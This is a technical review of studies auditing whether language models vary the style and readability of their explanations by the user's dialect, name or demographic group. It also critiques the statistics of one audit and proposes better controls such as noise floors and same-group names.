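Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that models change the difficulty of their explanations, though their study varied the dialect of a question rather than a name. They compared questions in Standard American English with the same questions in African American English, a variety spoken mainly by Black Americans that has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be in his house" describes a habit.

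The researchers used 2,850 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and 1,333 logic questions. GPT-4 Turbo rephrased the questions as a user might, and a language model then converted them into African American English. Seven models answered both versions. The prompt always asked for an explanation of fewer than 400 words in Standard American English, so the models were not simply replying in the user's dialect.

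Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty with Flesch Reading Ease, an older relative of the grade level in which a higher score means an easier text:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.5 | 48.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.4 | 51.4 | 5.0 |
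| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 58.0 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.8 | 52.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 45.2 | 50.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.6 | 62.8 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.7 | 43.3 | 4.6 |

All seven models wrote explanations that were easier to read when the question was in African American English, and every difference was statistically significant. GPT-4's difference of 8 points is equivalent to about nine fewer syllables per 100 words, or eight fewer words per sentence. This lowers the grade level by 1.1 if the whole difference comes from syllables, or by 3.1 if it all comes from sentence length.

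The differences are all in the same direction, so they are much stronger evidence of a systematic effect than an average absolute gap. Explanations of questions in African American English also contained more pronouns, positive words and tentative words.

In a further test, two of the models gave their answer first and justified it afterwards. This order is closer to that of a decision explanation, which also starts with the outcome. GPT-3.5's difference grew from 5.0 to 9.7 points, while GPT-4's barely changed (5.0 to 5.6).

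But the models may have been reacting to the wording of the questions rather than to the users' race. In one question about computing, the conversion changed "implemented in a different language" to "made in a foreign language". Tonneau and colleagues found that rewriting prompts in this dialect lowered the prompts' own grade level. One of their models, OLMo-2, never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers.

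The models also made more mistakes on the converted questions. For instance, GPT-4's accuracy on humanities questions fell from 80.4% to 68.7%, so some of the paired explanations were for different answers. Conversion errors probably account for only part of the drop in accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues translated a sample of converted questions back into Standard American English, 93.7% had kept their meaning.

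The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when only a name changes. It also used exam questions rather than decisions about people, and all seven models are now old.

### Prompts that describe the reader

Earlier evidence comes from prompts that state who the reader is. In *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 explain why news headlines were true or false in a way that would "appeal to" a particular kind of reader. They changed one detail about the reader at a time. They call their measure the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, but higher scores mean easier text, as in Flesch Reading Ease.

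| Reader in the prompt | Readability score |
|---|---|
| No description | 40.7 |
| Uneducated, conservative White man aged 30–49 | 56.0 |
| Same, but liberal | 56.0 |
| Same, but Black | 59.3 |
| Same, but a woman | 51.6 |
| Same, but 65 or older | 55.0 |
| Same, but educated | 38.4 |

Education made by far the largest difference, but GPT-4 also wrote significantly easier text for a Black reader than for a White reader with the same education, and significantly harder text for a woman than for a man. Because the prompt asked GPT-4 to tailor the text, these results show its assumptions about each group. They don't show whether it would make the same adjustments unasked.

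In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), versions of GPT and Claude explained medical diagnoses to patients whose background the prompt described. Their explanations became more complex as the patient's education rose, but varied only slightly with gender or geographical group. Adjusting to education is easier to defend than adjusting to race, because education is somewhat related to reading ability. Even so, plenty of educated people would also prefer a plain explanation.

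### Whether simpler wording is better

The usual standards for public information favor easier text, and by those standards the people who asked in Standard American English got worse explanations. The American Medical Association and the US National Institutes of Health recommend a sixth-grade reading level, according to *How artificial intelligence can provide information about subdural hematoma*. *The readability of general practice websites* gives a reading ease of at least 60 as the target for plain English. Of the 14 averages in Zhou and colleagues' results, only Gemma 2's score for African American English meets that target.

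*Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) found that models' replies to hate speech typically required college-level reading skills, and warned that this could exclude marginalised groups who might benefit most from accessible replies.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless consider the difference a likely harm, because an easier explanation may have lost depth. The explanations were similar in length, which makes large omissions less likely, but the researchers did not compare the number or quality of the reasons in each one.

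A smaller gap in reading ease is not necessarily an improvement, and an audit that reported only the gap would not show whether explanations had become harder to read for everyone. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to be clear and accessible across varieties of English, the gap fell from 8.0 points to 2.7, but reading ease fell for both groups, from 48.5 to 41.2 for African American English and from 40.5 to 38.5 for Standard American English.

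Simpler wording helps if the reader still learns as much. Explanation A is easier to read than B, gives as many reasons and adds advice, so the applicant who receives it is better off. The curt hiring refusal is easier to read than both, at grade 7.2, but gives no specific reason. In Rickman's care summaries, "complications" was simpler than a list of illnesses but left out what a social worker needed to know. A readability score cannot distinguish these cases, so an auditor also has to check the content. Checking content is harder to automate, and *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023) notes that researchers have no standard way to measure how accurately a simplified text conveys the original.

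Some technical terms are worth keeping. A patient who knows the name of her condition can look it up, and a borrower who has seen the word "utilization" in a refusal letter may recognise it on a credit report. An explanation can use the term and define it in a few plain words, which helps people who know it as well as those who don't.

The reader may also be someone other than the person the decision is about, such as a loan officer or a nurse. Simplifying a triage note because of the patient's name would not help the nurse, and the patient might never see it.

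Even tailoring an explanation to its reader can backfire if the guess about the reader is wrong. Gabriel and colleagues asked people to rate explanations on a four-point scale. The average rating was 2.90 when at least two of the five details in the prompt matched the reader, 2.61 when fewer did, and 2.71 for explanations with no tailoring. The details included politics, so the explanations varied in more than reading difficulty.

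*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested a chat interface that lets readers set the complexity of an answer. It measured jargon, information and length separately at each level.

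## Telling a group effect from ordinary variation

A language model seldom writes the same text for two different prompts, even when they differ only in irrelevant details. Before attributing a difference in style to a demographic group, an auditor has to know how much the style would have varied if the group had stayed the same.

Ordinary variation can be almost as large as an apparent group effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, to the model DeepSeek-R1. Switching the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording one sentence while keeping its meaning changed the answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the reworded questions, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias.

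Yang and colleagues' explanation is that every edit changes more than one thing, so a model may react to the new wording itself as well as to the race or gender it conveys.

### Why every metric passes Veldanda's test

Veldanda reports significant gaps on every metric, with all p-values below 10⁻⁶². A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. The test only checks whether absolute gaps tend to be above zero, which they are whenever two texts get different scores, so ordinary variation between texts could also produce small p-values.

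The test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which has three steps:

1. Discard the pairs with a gap of exactly zero.
2. Rank the remaining gaps by size, from 1 for the smallest to *n* for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive gaps. If positive and negative gaps were equally common and equally large, this sum would be about half the total of all the ranks.

Absolute gaps are never negative, so the positive gaps always get all the ranks. With five pairs, those ranks sum to 15, the maximum. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of all five being positive would be 1/32, or about 0.03. Any five pairs of texts with different word counts therefore give a significant result at the usual 5% level, whether the texts in each pair differ by one word or by a hundred.

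For large samples, software converts the sum into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the sum and its expected value:

z = [n(n + 1)/2 − n(n + 1)/4] / √[n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24]

With 400 nonzero gaps, z is (80,200 − 40,100)/2,313.7, or 17.33, and p is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷. The calculation does not use the sizes of the gaps.

Veldanda then corrects for running eight tests. The correction, known as Benjamini-Hochberg, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. If four p-values tie for smallest, all four end up multiplied by 8/4, which doubles them to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷. This is exactly the figure Veldanda reports for sentiment, reading grade, type-token ratio and the measure of how much an explanation changes with the decision. (The paper gives only 396 usable pairs for that last measure, which should have made its p-value slightly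 larger.)

The other four p-values are larger because more of the pairs had identical scores. The p-value for domain-term density, 3.2 × 10⁻⁶⁷, corresponds to 399 pairs with different scores, and the one for word count corresponds to about 390. The p-values therefore reflect only how many pairs had different scores. They would be just as small if the models had varied their explanations at random.

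The same test is informative for signed gaps, which can be negative. Van den Bulck and colleagues applied it to signed gaps between paired explanations of the same case. Their effect size is the number of positive gaps minus the number of negative ones, divided by the number of both. It is 0 when there are as many positive gaps as negative ones and 1 when every gap is positive, so it would always be 1 for absolute gaps.

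### Why Cohen's d misleads here

Veldanda treats Cohen's d, not the p-values, as the main evidence of how large the gaps are. Here, d is the mean absolute gap divided by the standard deviation of the absolute gaps. The overall values range from 0.46 for word count to 0.86 for reading grade, and Veldanda calls values of 0.8 or above large.

These labels make sense only if d is close to 0 when there is no effect. Suppose the group makes no difference, and the signed gaps are normal (bell-shaped) noise around zero with a standard deviation of σ. Then:

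mean absolute gap = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.798σ

standard deviation of absolute gaps = σ√(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.603σ

d ≈ 0.798/0.603 ≈ 1.32

The σ cancels out, so d is 1.32 whether the noise amounts to one word or a hundred. Pure noise would therefore produce a larger effect size than any of Veldanda's overall results.

With signed gaps, the same noise would produce a d of only about 0.04 in either direction over 400 pairs. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that answer surveys in place of people, used repeated runs to estimate this kind of baseline and found about 0.09 for 100 simulated respondents.

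Veldanda's values fall below 1.32 because the gaps are more skewed than normally distributed noise would make them. A few huge gaps raise the standard deviation more than they raise the mean, which lowers d. In the earlier example of ten pairs, nine with a gap of 13 words and one with a gap of 180, d is about 0.6. If the largest gap shrank from 180 words to 20, d would rise above 6, even though the explanations would be much closer in length.

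So we can't use d to rank the metrics either. Veldanda concludes from d that reading level and hedging vary more across groups than length does, but word count may have the lowest d only because Qwen3's occasional one-line dismissals create extreme gaps in length.

*Plausible but Not Valid* points out that a model that shifts every answer by the same tiny amount gets a large d, even with signed gaps, because the shifts hardly vary. An auditor should always report the gap in its original units (words, grades or points) as well.

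### How much two ordinary texts differ

Suppose a model's explanations of a decision vary in length with a standard deviation of 20 words, and demographic group has no effect on them. The difference in length between two such explanations has a standard deviation of 20√2, or 28.3 words. Multiplying by 0.798 gives an average absolute difference of 22.6 words.

By the same calculation, a standard deviation of 26.5 words would be enough to produce Veldanda's mean gap of 29.9 words. The median gap of 13.5 words would require a standard deviation of only about 14 words, which is small for a 200-word text.

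Veldanda's models ran at temperature 0, so they should have varied less than this on repeated runs of the same prompt, but some variation can remain. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt five times at temperature 0. Three of the four models they ran on their own computer gave the same answers every time, and the fourth almost did. GPT-OSS 20B, which they ran through the hosting company Groq, gave conflicting answers in 22 of 960 comparisons.

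Three of Veldanda's five models also ran on Groq, including GPT-OSS 120B, the larger version of the same model. A hosting company processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly alter the arithmetic behind each word. If this changes one word early in an explanation, the rest may change too. Veldanda stored the responses so that others could repeat the analysis, but the stored responses don't show whether the models would write the same explanations again.

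Setting the temperature to 0 also does not remove the variation that comes from changing the prompt. When two words are almost equally likely, a new name can change which one the model picks, whichever group the name belongs to. This is probably the main source of ordinary variation in Veldanda's experiment, and running the same prompt twice would not reveal it.

### What the gaps still show

The gaps are real, and an applicant who gets a one-line dismissal is worse off than one who gets a full explanation, whatever caused the difference.

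If the cause is ordinary variation, the problem is arbitrariness, not group unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard's condition allows a model to write both good and bad letters, as long as both groups receive the same mix. Telling the model to treat groups equally would not help, because it may already be doing so. The organisation would need a more consistent model, or a check that every letter gives a reason.

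Signed gaps, which Veldanda reports for each demographic axis, are better evidence of a group effect because random differences tend to cancel out.

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. A model with large absolute gaps may treat groups differently, or may just react strongly to any change in the prompt. Dividing each model's average gap by its noise floor would help separate these explanations, but Veldanda did not measure noise floors.

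### Measuring the noise floor

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors for AI agents that work through a hospital case in stages, from triage to prescribing. They ran 16 invented cases repeatedly with identical prompts, usually ten times each. Their main model, an endpoint that identified itself as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs of the same case. This rate was 2.2% for whether to send the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate of disagreement ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

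The researchers had to measure each model's noise floor because nothing they knew about the models predicted it. For example, the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest noise floors.

A pilot shows how easily an auditor could mistake noise for bias. When the researchers instead described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), 6 of 24 decisions changed. When they reran the original description, 5 of 24 changed. They later found that one step of the original prompts had contained extra wording, so this comparison was flawed.

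Comparing the two rates is still a weak test. Suppose a model prescribes a drug with probability p for one group and q for the other. If we run each prompt once, the chance that the two decisions differ is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average noise floor + (p − q)²

If p and q are the chances that each group gets the drug, the noise floors are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), the chances that two runs for the same group differ. When p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the noise floors average 0.49, and the chance that a run for one group differs from a run for the other is 0.50. A ten-point disadvantage for one group therefore raises the rate of changed decisions by only one point, which an auditor would easily miss. Comparing how often each group gets the drug would show the full ten points.

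Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a signed test for direction. They also warn that a rate within the noise floor is not evidence of fairness.

Absolute gaps in text have the same weakness. In the example with a standard deviation of 20 words, if the model now writes five fewer words for group B on average, the mean absolute gap rises only from 22.6 to 22.9 words, while the mean signed gap moves from 0 to −5. Absolute gaps can therefore suggest a group effect when there is none, or hide a real one.

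### Choosing the right control

The simplest control is to repeat the same prompt and measure how much the outputs vary. *FairPair* (2024), an early method for comparing generated texts, divides the difference between groups by this variation, so a value near 1 means chance variation could explain the difference. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) likewise uses embeddings of the outputs to compare the effect of changing a prompt with the model's ordinary variability.

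Repeated runs of the same prompt cannot show how much an irrelevant edit changes a model's output. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) found that standard tests too often flagged a significant change when a rewording didn't change the meaning. If an auditor compares the effect of a name change only with the variation between repeated runs, almost any name might seem to have an effect.

A better control for a name is another name from the same group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews's audit of emergency triage, includes a test that replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, both of which the paper classes as Black women's names, and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. If this changes an explanation as much as replacing Keisha with Emily does, the size of the difference between the Keisha and Emily explanations is no evidence that race matters.

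When the demographic signal is an age or a religion, a paraphrase can serve as the control. Yang and colleagues used paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the demographic edit, because a larger edit will probably alter the output more. They then compared the two effects question by question. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. Their method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it does not remove every effect.

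A control also needs a suitable statistic. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each name change with 20 random word substitutions of the same length, which is a generous number. It counts a "win" when the name change alters the verdict and at least one of the 20 substitutions does not, and it requires wins in more than 55% of cases. But the share of wins cannot exceed the share of verdicts that the name changes. If names altered 20% of verdicts and random words altered none, the test would miss an obvious name effect.

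### One unusual name

A pain study by Young and Matthews shows why a test needs several names for each group. Young and Matthews asked four models to rate the pain of patients in six cases, using two names for each combination of race and sex, and compared every other group with White men. Google's Gemma 3 gave all seven other groups slightly higher ratings than White men.

Almost the entire difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two White men's names. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model took everyone else's pain more seriously than White men's, a difference they would hardly have seen with Todd Walsh alone.

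The differences are small, and Young and Matthews did not test the names separately, so Greg Baker's low ratings may be due to chance. Either way, the ratings do not support a conclusion about White men.

### Five models, one template

Veldanda's signed tests treat every prompt pair as a separate observation, but the five models' prompts use the same names for each template, and the models may respond to those names in similar ways.

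Suppose running 20 templates through five models gives 100 pairs, and group B gets the shorter explanation in 65 of them. If the 100 results are independent, a sign test (which checks whether one direction is more common than a coin toss would produce) gives p = 0.004. If all five models always give the same result on a template, there are only 20 independent results, 13 of them against group B, and p is 0.26. The correct p-value will usually lie between these two, depending on how similar the models' results are.

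A simple remedy is to average the results for each template first and then test the averages. Young and Matthews did this with their medical cases in the larger of their two studies. With six cases, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, however many answers the researchers collect. That is too large to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons, so Young and Matthews based their main conclusions on another set of 50 cases.

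The average for each template should still cover exactly the same scenarios for both groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of their hiring test with reworded instructions, applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale under one of the new wordings, and those with White names averaged 3.43. But the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the new wording made almost no difference.

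### Null results and what they rule out

Several audits with these controls have found little or no group difference in decisions and ratings. They did not measure the style of explanations, so they cannot show whether the gaps Veldanda reported come from the group. They do show that little or no apparent group effect may remain once researchers account for ordinary variation.

In Young and Matthews' larger study, 17 models in 24 configurations gave 58,080 answers about pain and opioid prescriptions. None of the 1,386 comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer more often than rerunning the same prompt with a new random seed, by a median of half a percentage point.

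Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model. In all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid offers than White men, and the prompt explicitly stated the patient's race. The pattern may therefore be a small effect of the racial label, and it is the opposite of the undertreatment of Black patients that the researchers were looking for.

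A null result means little if the study was too small to detect a difference, so Young and Matthews calculated which differences their data could rule out. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, every difference in pain ratings was reliably smaller than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and their first study, with six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

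To check whether their audit could find a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added one of known size to the triage rankings and ran the usual analysis.

| Planted difference | Difference the analysis found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger differences but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The main result, that none of the 36 planned comparisons across 40,726 requests remained statistically significant after correction, is therefore good evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones.

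With more rankings collected for hiring, the study could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. It had set its threshold at 0.067 places, the penalty for Asian applicants reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. Its lending and triage rankings were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, in which they divided names from a single group into made-up groups. Any difference found between the made-up groups is a false alarm, so the test shows how often the method produces one.

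### Small effects that survive

Some effects remain after controls. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found that the writing style of a bank complaint had small but consistent effects on the remedy AI systems chose. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote real complaints in 36 styles meant to reflect different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and compensation.

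Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then committed to hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints. Styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies. In the new sample, no gap in the compensation rate exceeded half a percentage point. Where people lived made no detectable difference.

One of the three systems, called Jev, gives a probability for each remedy instead of a single answer. Priest measured how far apart two sets of probabilities were on a scale from 0 to 1 and found these averages:

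| What changed | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same text again) | 0.021 |
| Order of the answer options reversed | 0.058 |
| Rewriting model, with the style unchanged | 0.091 |
| Rewriting model and style | 0.092 |

Nearly all of the 0.092 distance remains when the style stays the same, so an auditor who saw only that figure might wrongly think the writer's background had a substantial effect. The signed comparisons still showed a consistent direction, which these distances alone could not show.

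Priest also changed facts in the complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error. These changes shifted the outcomes by 49 to 387 times the largest style gap, so the style gaps cannot be small because the systems ignored the text.

Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about compensation in 2.6 to 6.3% of comparisons, far above the average gaps between groups. So for an individual, chance differences in wording mattered more than the group the style suggested. Two AI checkers flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but decisions still differed between versions when Priest excluded the flagged texts.

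This study measured the style of the complaints, not the explanations, and the styles were models' imitations of how groups write. It shows that a small group effect can exist within much larger ordinary variation, and that detecting it takes many texts and a comparison that keeps the direction of each difference.

Nghiem and colleagues come closest to applying these controls to the style of generated text. They had models summarize each résumé twice under the same name, then compared the vocabulary overlap between those two summaries with the overlap between summaries written under different names. Changing the name reduced the overlap slightly more than rerunning the model did, especially in the later sentences.

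Nghiem and colleagues tested group averages by shuffling the group labels among the eight summaries of each résumé, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. The largest difference in average VADER score was only about 0.01. The summaries varied mainly in how the models evaluated candidates. This variation was strongest in a minority of extreme cases and did not consistently favour any group, a pattern the researchers call symmetric instability.

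However, each résumé appeared under only one name per group, so changing the name always changed the group too. The extra variation in vocabulary could therefore come from individual names rather than group differences. The four-sentence format and neutral pronouns also left less room for differences in style than a freely written refusal would.

### A better audit of explanation style

An improved version of Veldanda's experiment could keep the 80 templates and the fixed decisions but use ten names per group for each template instead of one, and run every prompt twice. For two groups, this gives 3,200 explanations per model, or 16,000 for five models, compared with Veldanda's 800.

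The extra texts would let an auditor compare three kinds of gap:

| Comparison | Possible causes of the gap |
|---|---|
| Same name, two runs | Variation between runs |
| Two names from the same group | Variation between runs, reaction to individual names |
| Two names from different groups | Variation between runs, reaction to individual names, effect of the group |

If the average gap in length were 5 words between runs, 25 between names from the same group and 26 between names from different groups, most of the 26-word gap would come from the individual names. One group could still be at a consistent disadvantage even though the last two averages differ by only one word, so the main result should be the average signed gap between groups.

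More names would also make the signed gap much more precise. Young and Matthews estimate that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference 2.8 times its standard error. With 80 templates, one name per group and a standard deviation of 20 words, the smallest difference detectable at that rate is 8.9 words. With ten names per group, it falls to 2.8 words.

This assumes that the effects of individual names are independent across templates. They would not be if the same ten names appeared in all 80, because an unusual name would then affect every template. The auditor should draw different names for different templates from a longer list, and match the groups' names on social class and frequency as far as possible. The analysis should account for the correlation between results that share a template or a name.

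An auditor could test both the metrics and the statistics by introducing a known difference between groups. For example, deleting a 20-word sentence from every fifth explanation for group B should lower that group's average by 4 words. If the deleted sentence gave a distinct reason, elaboration depth should also fall by one in each edited explanation. If the audit doesn't detect the missing reasons, it cannot show that two groups get equally many reasons.

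The auditor should also choose a few main comparisons before collecting the data. Seven style metrics, five demographic axes and five models make 175 comparisons, and about nine would pass the 5% threshold by chance. For each chosen comparison, the plan should state the smallest gap that would matter to a reader, such as an average difference of half a reason per explanation. The results could then show that any gap is too small to matter, instead of only failing to find one.

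Averages would not reveal a model that usually writes similar explanations for every group but occasionally dismisses someone in a single line. Counting the very short explanations for each group would reveal this, again using the differences between names from the same group as a baseline.

The test should use the same settings as the system that people will use. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a test at temperature 0 is weak evidence about a system that runs at a higher temperature. They also recommend running the different versions of a prompt in random order and recording the time of each run. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and an update during the test could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between groups.

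Such an audit doesn't have to be expensive. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 short answers from commercial services. Full explanations would cost more, but probably not enough to make the controls unaffordable.

Young and Matthews asked models for a one-sentence reason with every answer and published the responses, but did not analyse the reasons. The reasons are too short to show much about length, but the dataset includes repeated runs and several names per group. Researchers could use it to test for differences in hedging and medical terminology without running a model again. They would have to compare answers that reached the same decision, because the models chose the treatment themselves.

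## Size of the gaps across models, decisions and groups

The gaps in Veldanda's experiment varied far more by model than by demographic axis. The two explanations in a prompt pair differed in length by an average of 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B, 5.9 times the average of 12.6 words for Llama 3.3 70B. For every metric, the largest average gap among the five axes was at most 1.45 times the smallest.

### Ranking the five models

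Veldanda ranked the models on eight metrics, with rank 1 for the largest average absolute gap, and then averaged each model's ranks. Seven of the metrics measure style, and the eighth measures how much an explanation changes with the decision.

| Model | Average rank | Largest gap on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.38 | Words, reasons, hedging, type-token ratio, domain terms |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.38 | Sentiment, change with the decision |
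| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.88 | Reading grade |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.12 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | None |

Llama and GPT-4.1 are practically tied. Their ranks over the eight metrics add up to 33 and 34, a difference of one place on one metric. Their combined total is 67, but it would be 72 if they were consistently fourth and fifth, as Veldanda describes them. On at least two metrics, one of them must have had a larger gap than Qwen3, GPT-OSS or Claude.

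Average ranks also don't show how far apart the models are. The average length gap over all five models was 29.9 words, so the average for GPT-OSS, Claude and GPT-4.1 must have been about 21 words. Qwen3 is therefore an outlier on length. GPT-OSS is an outlier on change with the decision. Its average gap was 0.344, compared with 0.128 for Qwen3 and about 0.05 for the other three.

Qwen3's first place on all five metrics may be largely due to one problem, its occasional dismissals of fewer than ten words, which affect every metric. Ranking the models again without the pairs that contain a very short text would show on how many metrics Qwen3 still comes first.

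The next table shows which combination of model and decision had the largest average gap on each metric.

| Metric | Model and decision | Average gap there | Average gap overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Qwen3, triage | 115.4 | 29.9 |
| Reasons | Qwen3, hiring | 8.95 | 3.74 |
| Hedging | Qwen3, hiring | 0.0226 | 0.0096 |
| Type-token ratio | Qwen3, triage | 0.148 | 0.045 |
| Domain terms | Qwen3, triage | 0.0373 | 0.0114 |
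| Sentiment | GPT-OSS, credit | 0.667 | 0.364 |
| Reading grade | Claude, legal | 4.95 | 2.03 |
| Change with the decision | GPT-OSS, legal | 0.503 | 0.126 |

The largest gap is in triage on three metrics, in hiring and legal judgment on two each, and in credit on one. Each of these gaps is the highest of 20 averages (five models times four decisions), and the highest of many noisy averages tends to be too high. A repeat of the experiment would probably produce smaller gaps for the same combinations of model and decision.

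Each of the 20 averages covers only 20 prompt pairs, so a few pairs can dominate it. Qwen3's triage gap of 115.4 words is a total difference of 2,308 words over its 20 pairs. The token limit allowed about 380 words per explanation, so six or seven pairs with one nearly empty explanation and one near the limit could account for the whole gap.

### Did the token limit cut explanations short?

Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, the two models with the largest gaps, can write out reasoning, hidden from the reader, before they answer. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, the two with the smallest gaps, do not. If the reasoning counted towards the 512-token limit, it may have left too little room for some explanations. Confirming this hypothesis would require looking at the responses.

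Documentation from Groq, which hosted both models, supports the first step. Its *API Reference* defines the limit as the maximum number of tokens that the model can generate in a response, and its *Reasoning* page describes reasoning as "part of the token output". Cerebras, which also hosts GPT-OSS 120B, states explicitly that reasoning tokens count towards the limit.

According to Groq, both models also reason by default, though customers can switch reasoning off for Qwen3 models and change GPT-OSS's effort from medium to low or high. Groq sets a default limit of 1,024 tokens for reasoning models, twice Veldanda's limit, and warns that even this may be too low for complex reasoning. Veldanda reports removing Qwen3's reasoning from the responses but does not mention switching it off.

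Suppose Qwen3 reasons for 300 tokens about Emily's application and 500 tokens about Lakisha's. That leaves 212 tokens (about 160 words) for Emily's explanation, which is enough to complete it, but only 12 tokens (about nine words) for Lakisha's, which is cut off. The extra 200 tokens of reasoning may have nothing to do with race.

The reasoning might also have filled the entire limit. By default, Groq returns a Qwen model's reasoning and answer as one text, with tags marking where the reasoning starts and ends. If the limit cut off the end tag, a program that searched for both tags would have left the reasoning in place. Some of Qwen3's multi-paragraph "explanations" could therefore be unfinished reasoning. Veldanda does not describe how the program handled such cases.

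The temperature setting may have made long reasoning more likely. Groq recommends a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3 32B when it reasons, and generally advises keeping reasoning models between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent repetition. Veldanda used 0, so Qwen3 may have repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

*Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, is an anecdotal report about the same host and one of the same models. GPT-OSS 120B, running on Groq, occasionally returned an empty text without an error message. Raising the token limit and choosing low reasoning effort helped. The developer suspected that the reasoning had used up the limit, but did not prove it.

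The hypothesis fits GPT-OSS less well than Qwen3. GPT-OSS's length gaps were probably much smaller, which suggests that it cut off far fewer explanations. It may still have cut off some of the texts that justify the opposite decision. Veldanda used those texts only to measure how explanations change with the decision, so a cut-off text would widen the gap between decisions without affecting the length gaps. Four of these texts, all from Qwen3 or GPT-OSS, were missing because of what Veldanda describes as API errors, but four are too few to establish a pattern.

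Qwen3's shortest texts would be the best evidence. If they stop mid-sentence, the limit probably cut them off. If they are complete sentences, like the curt refusal in the paper's opening example, the hypothesis is probably wrong. Groq's responses also include a field that gives why the model stopped. Veldanda stored the responses, so anyone with access could check this without running a model again.

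Even if the limit caused the fragments, the problem would be real, because an organisation using the same settings would send them out too. But the remedy would be a higher limit, and Qwen3's rank would be weak evidence of how it treats different groups.

### Which groups got more

The signed gaps matter more here because absolute gaps cannot show whether any group was consistently worse off. Veldanda reports signed gaps for five of the eight metrics, averaged over all models and decisions. In the table, a positive number means the first group scored higher, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05 in a sign test.

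| Groups compared | Pairs | Words | Reasons | Sentiment | Reading grade | Domain terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | +0.01 | −0.46 | 0.00 |
| Racial minorities and White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Older and younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Muslims and Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.04 | +0.58* | 0.00 |
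| Intersectional minorities and comparison group | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.01 | +0.26 | 0.00 |

Women received longer explanations than men in 60% of pairs, with almost no difference in tone. Veldanda treats a shorter explanation with fewer reasons as a disadvantage, so by that standard men were worse off.

Muslim applicants received fewer reasons than Christian applicants in 62% of pairs, and their explanations were 0.58 grades harder to read on average. Their explanations were also shorter in 65% of pairs (26 of 40), but that difference is not significant (p = 0.08).

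The race comparison has the largest sample and shows no significant signed gap on any of the five metrics. Minority applicants received the shorter explanation in 55% of pairs, but their explanations contained slightly more reasons on average. The paper's opening example, in which a Black woman is refused, is therefore not typical of the results for race.

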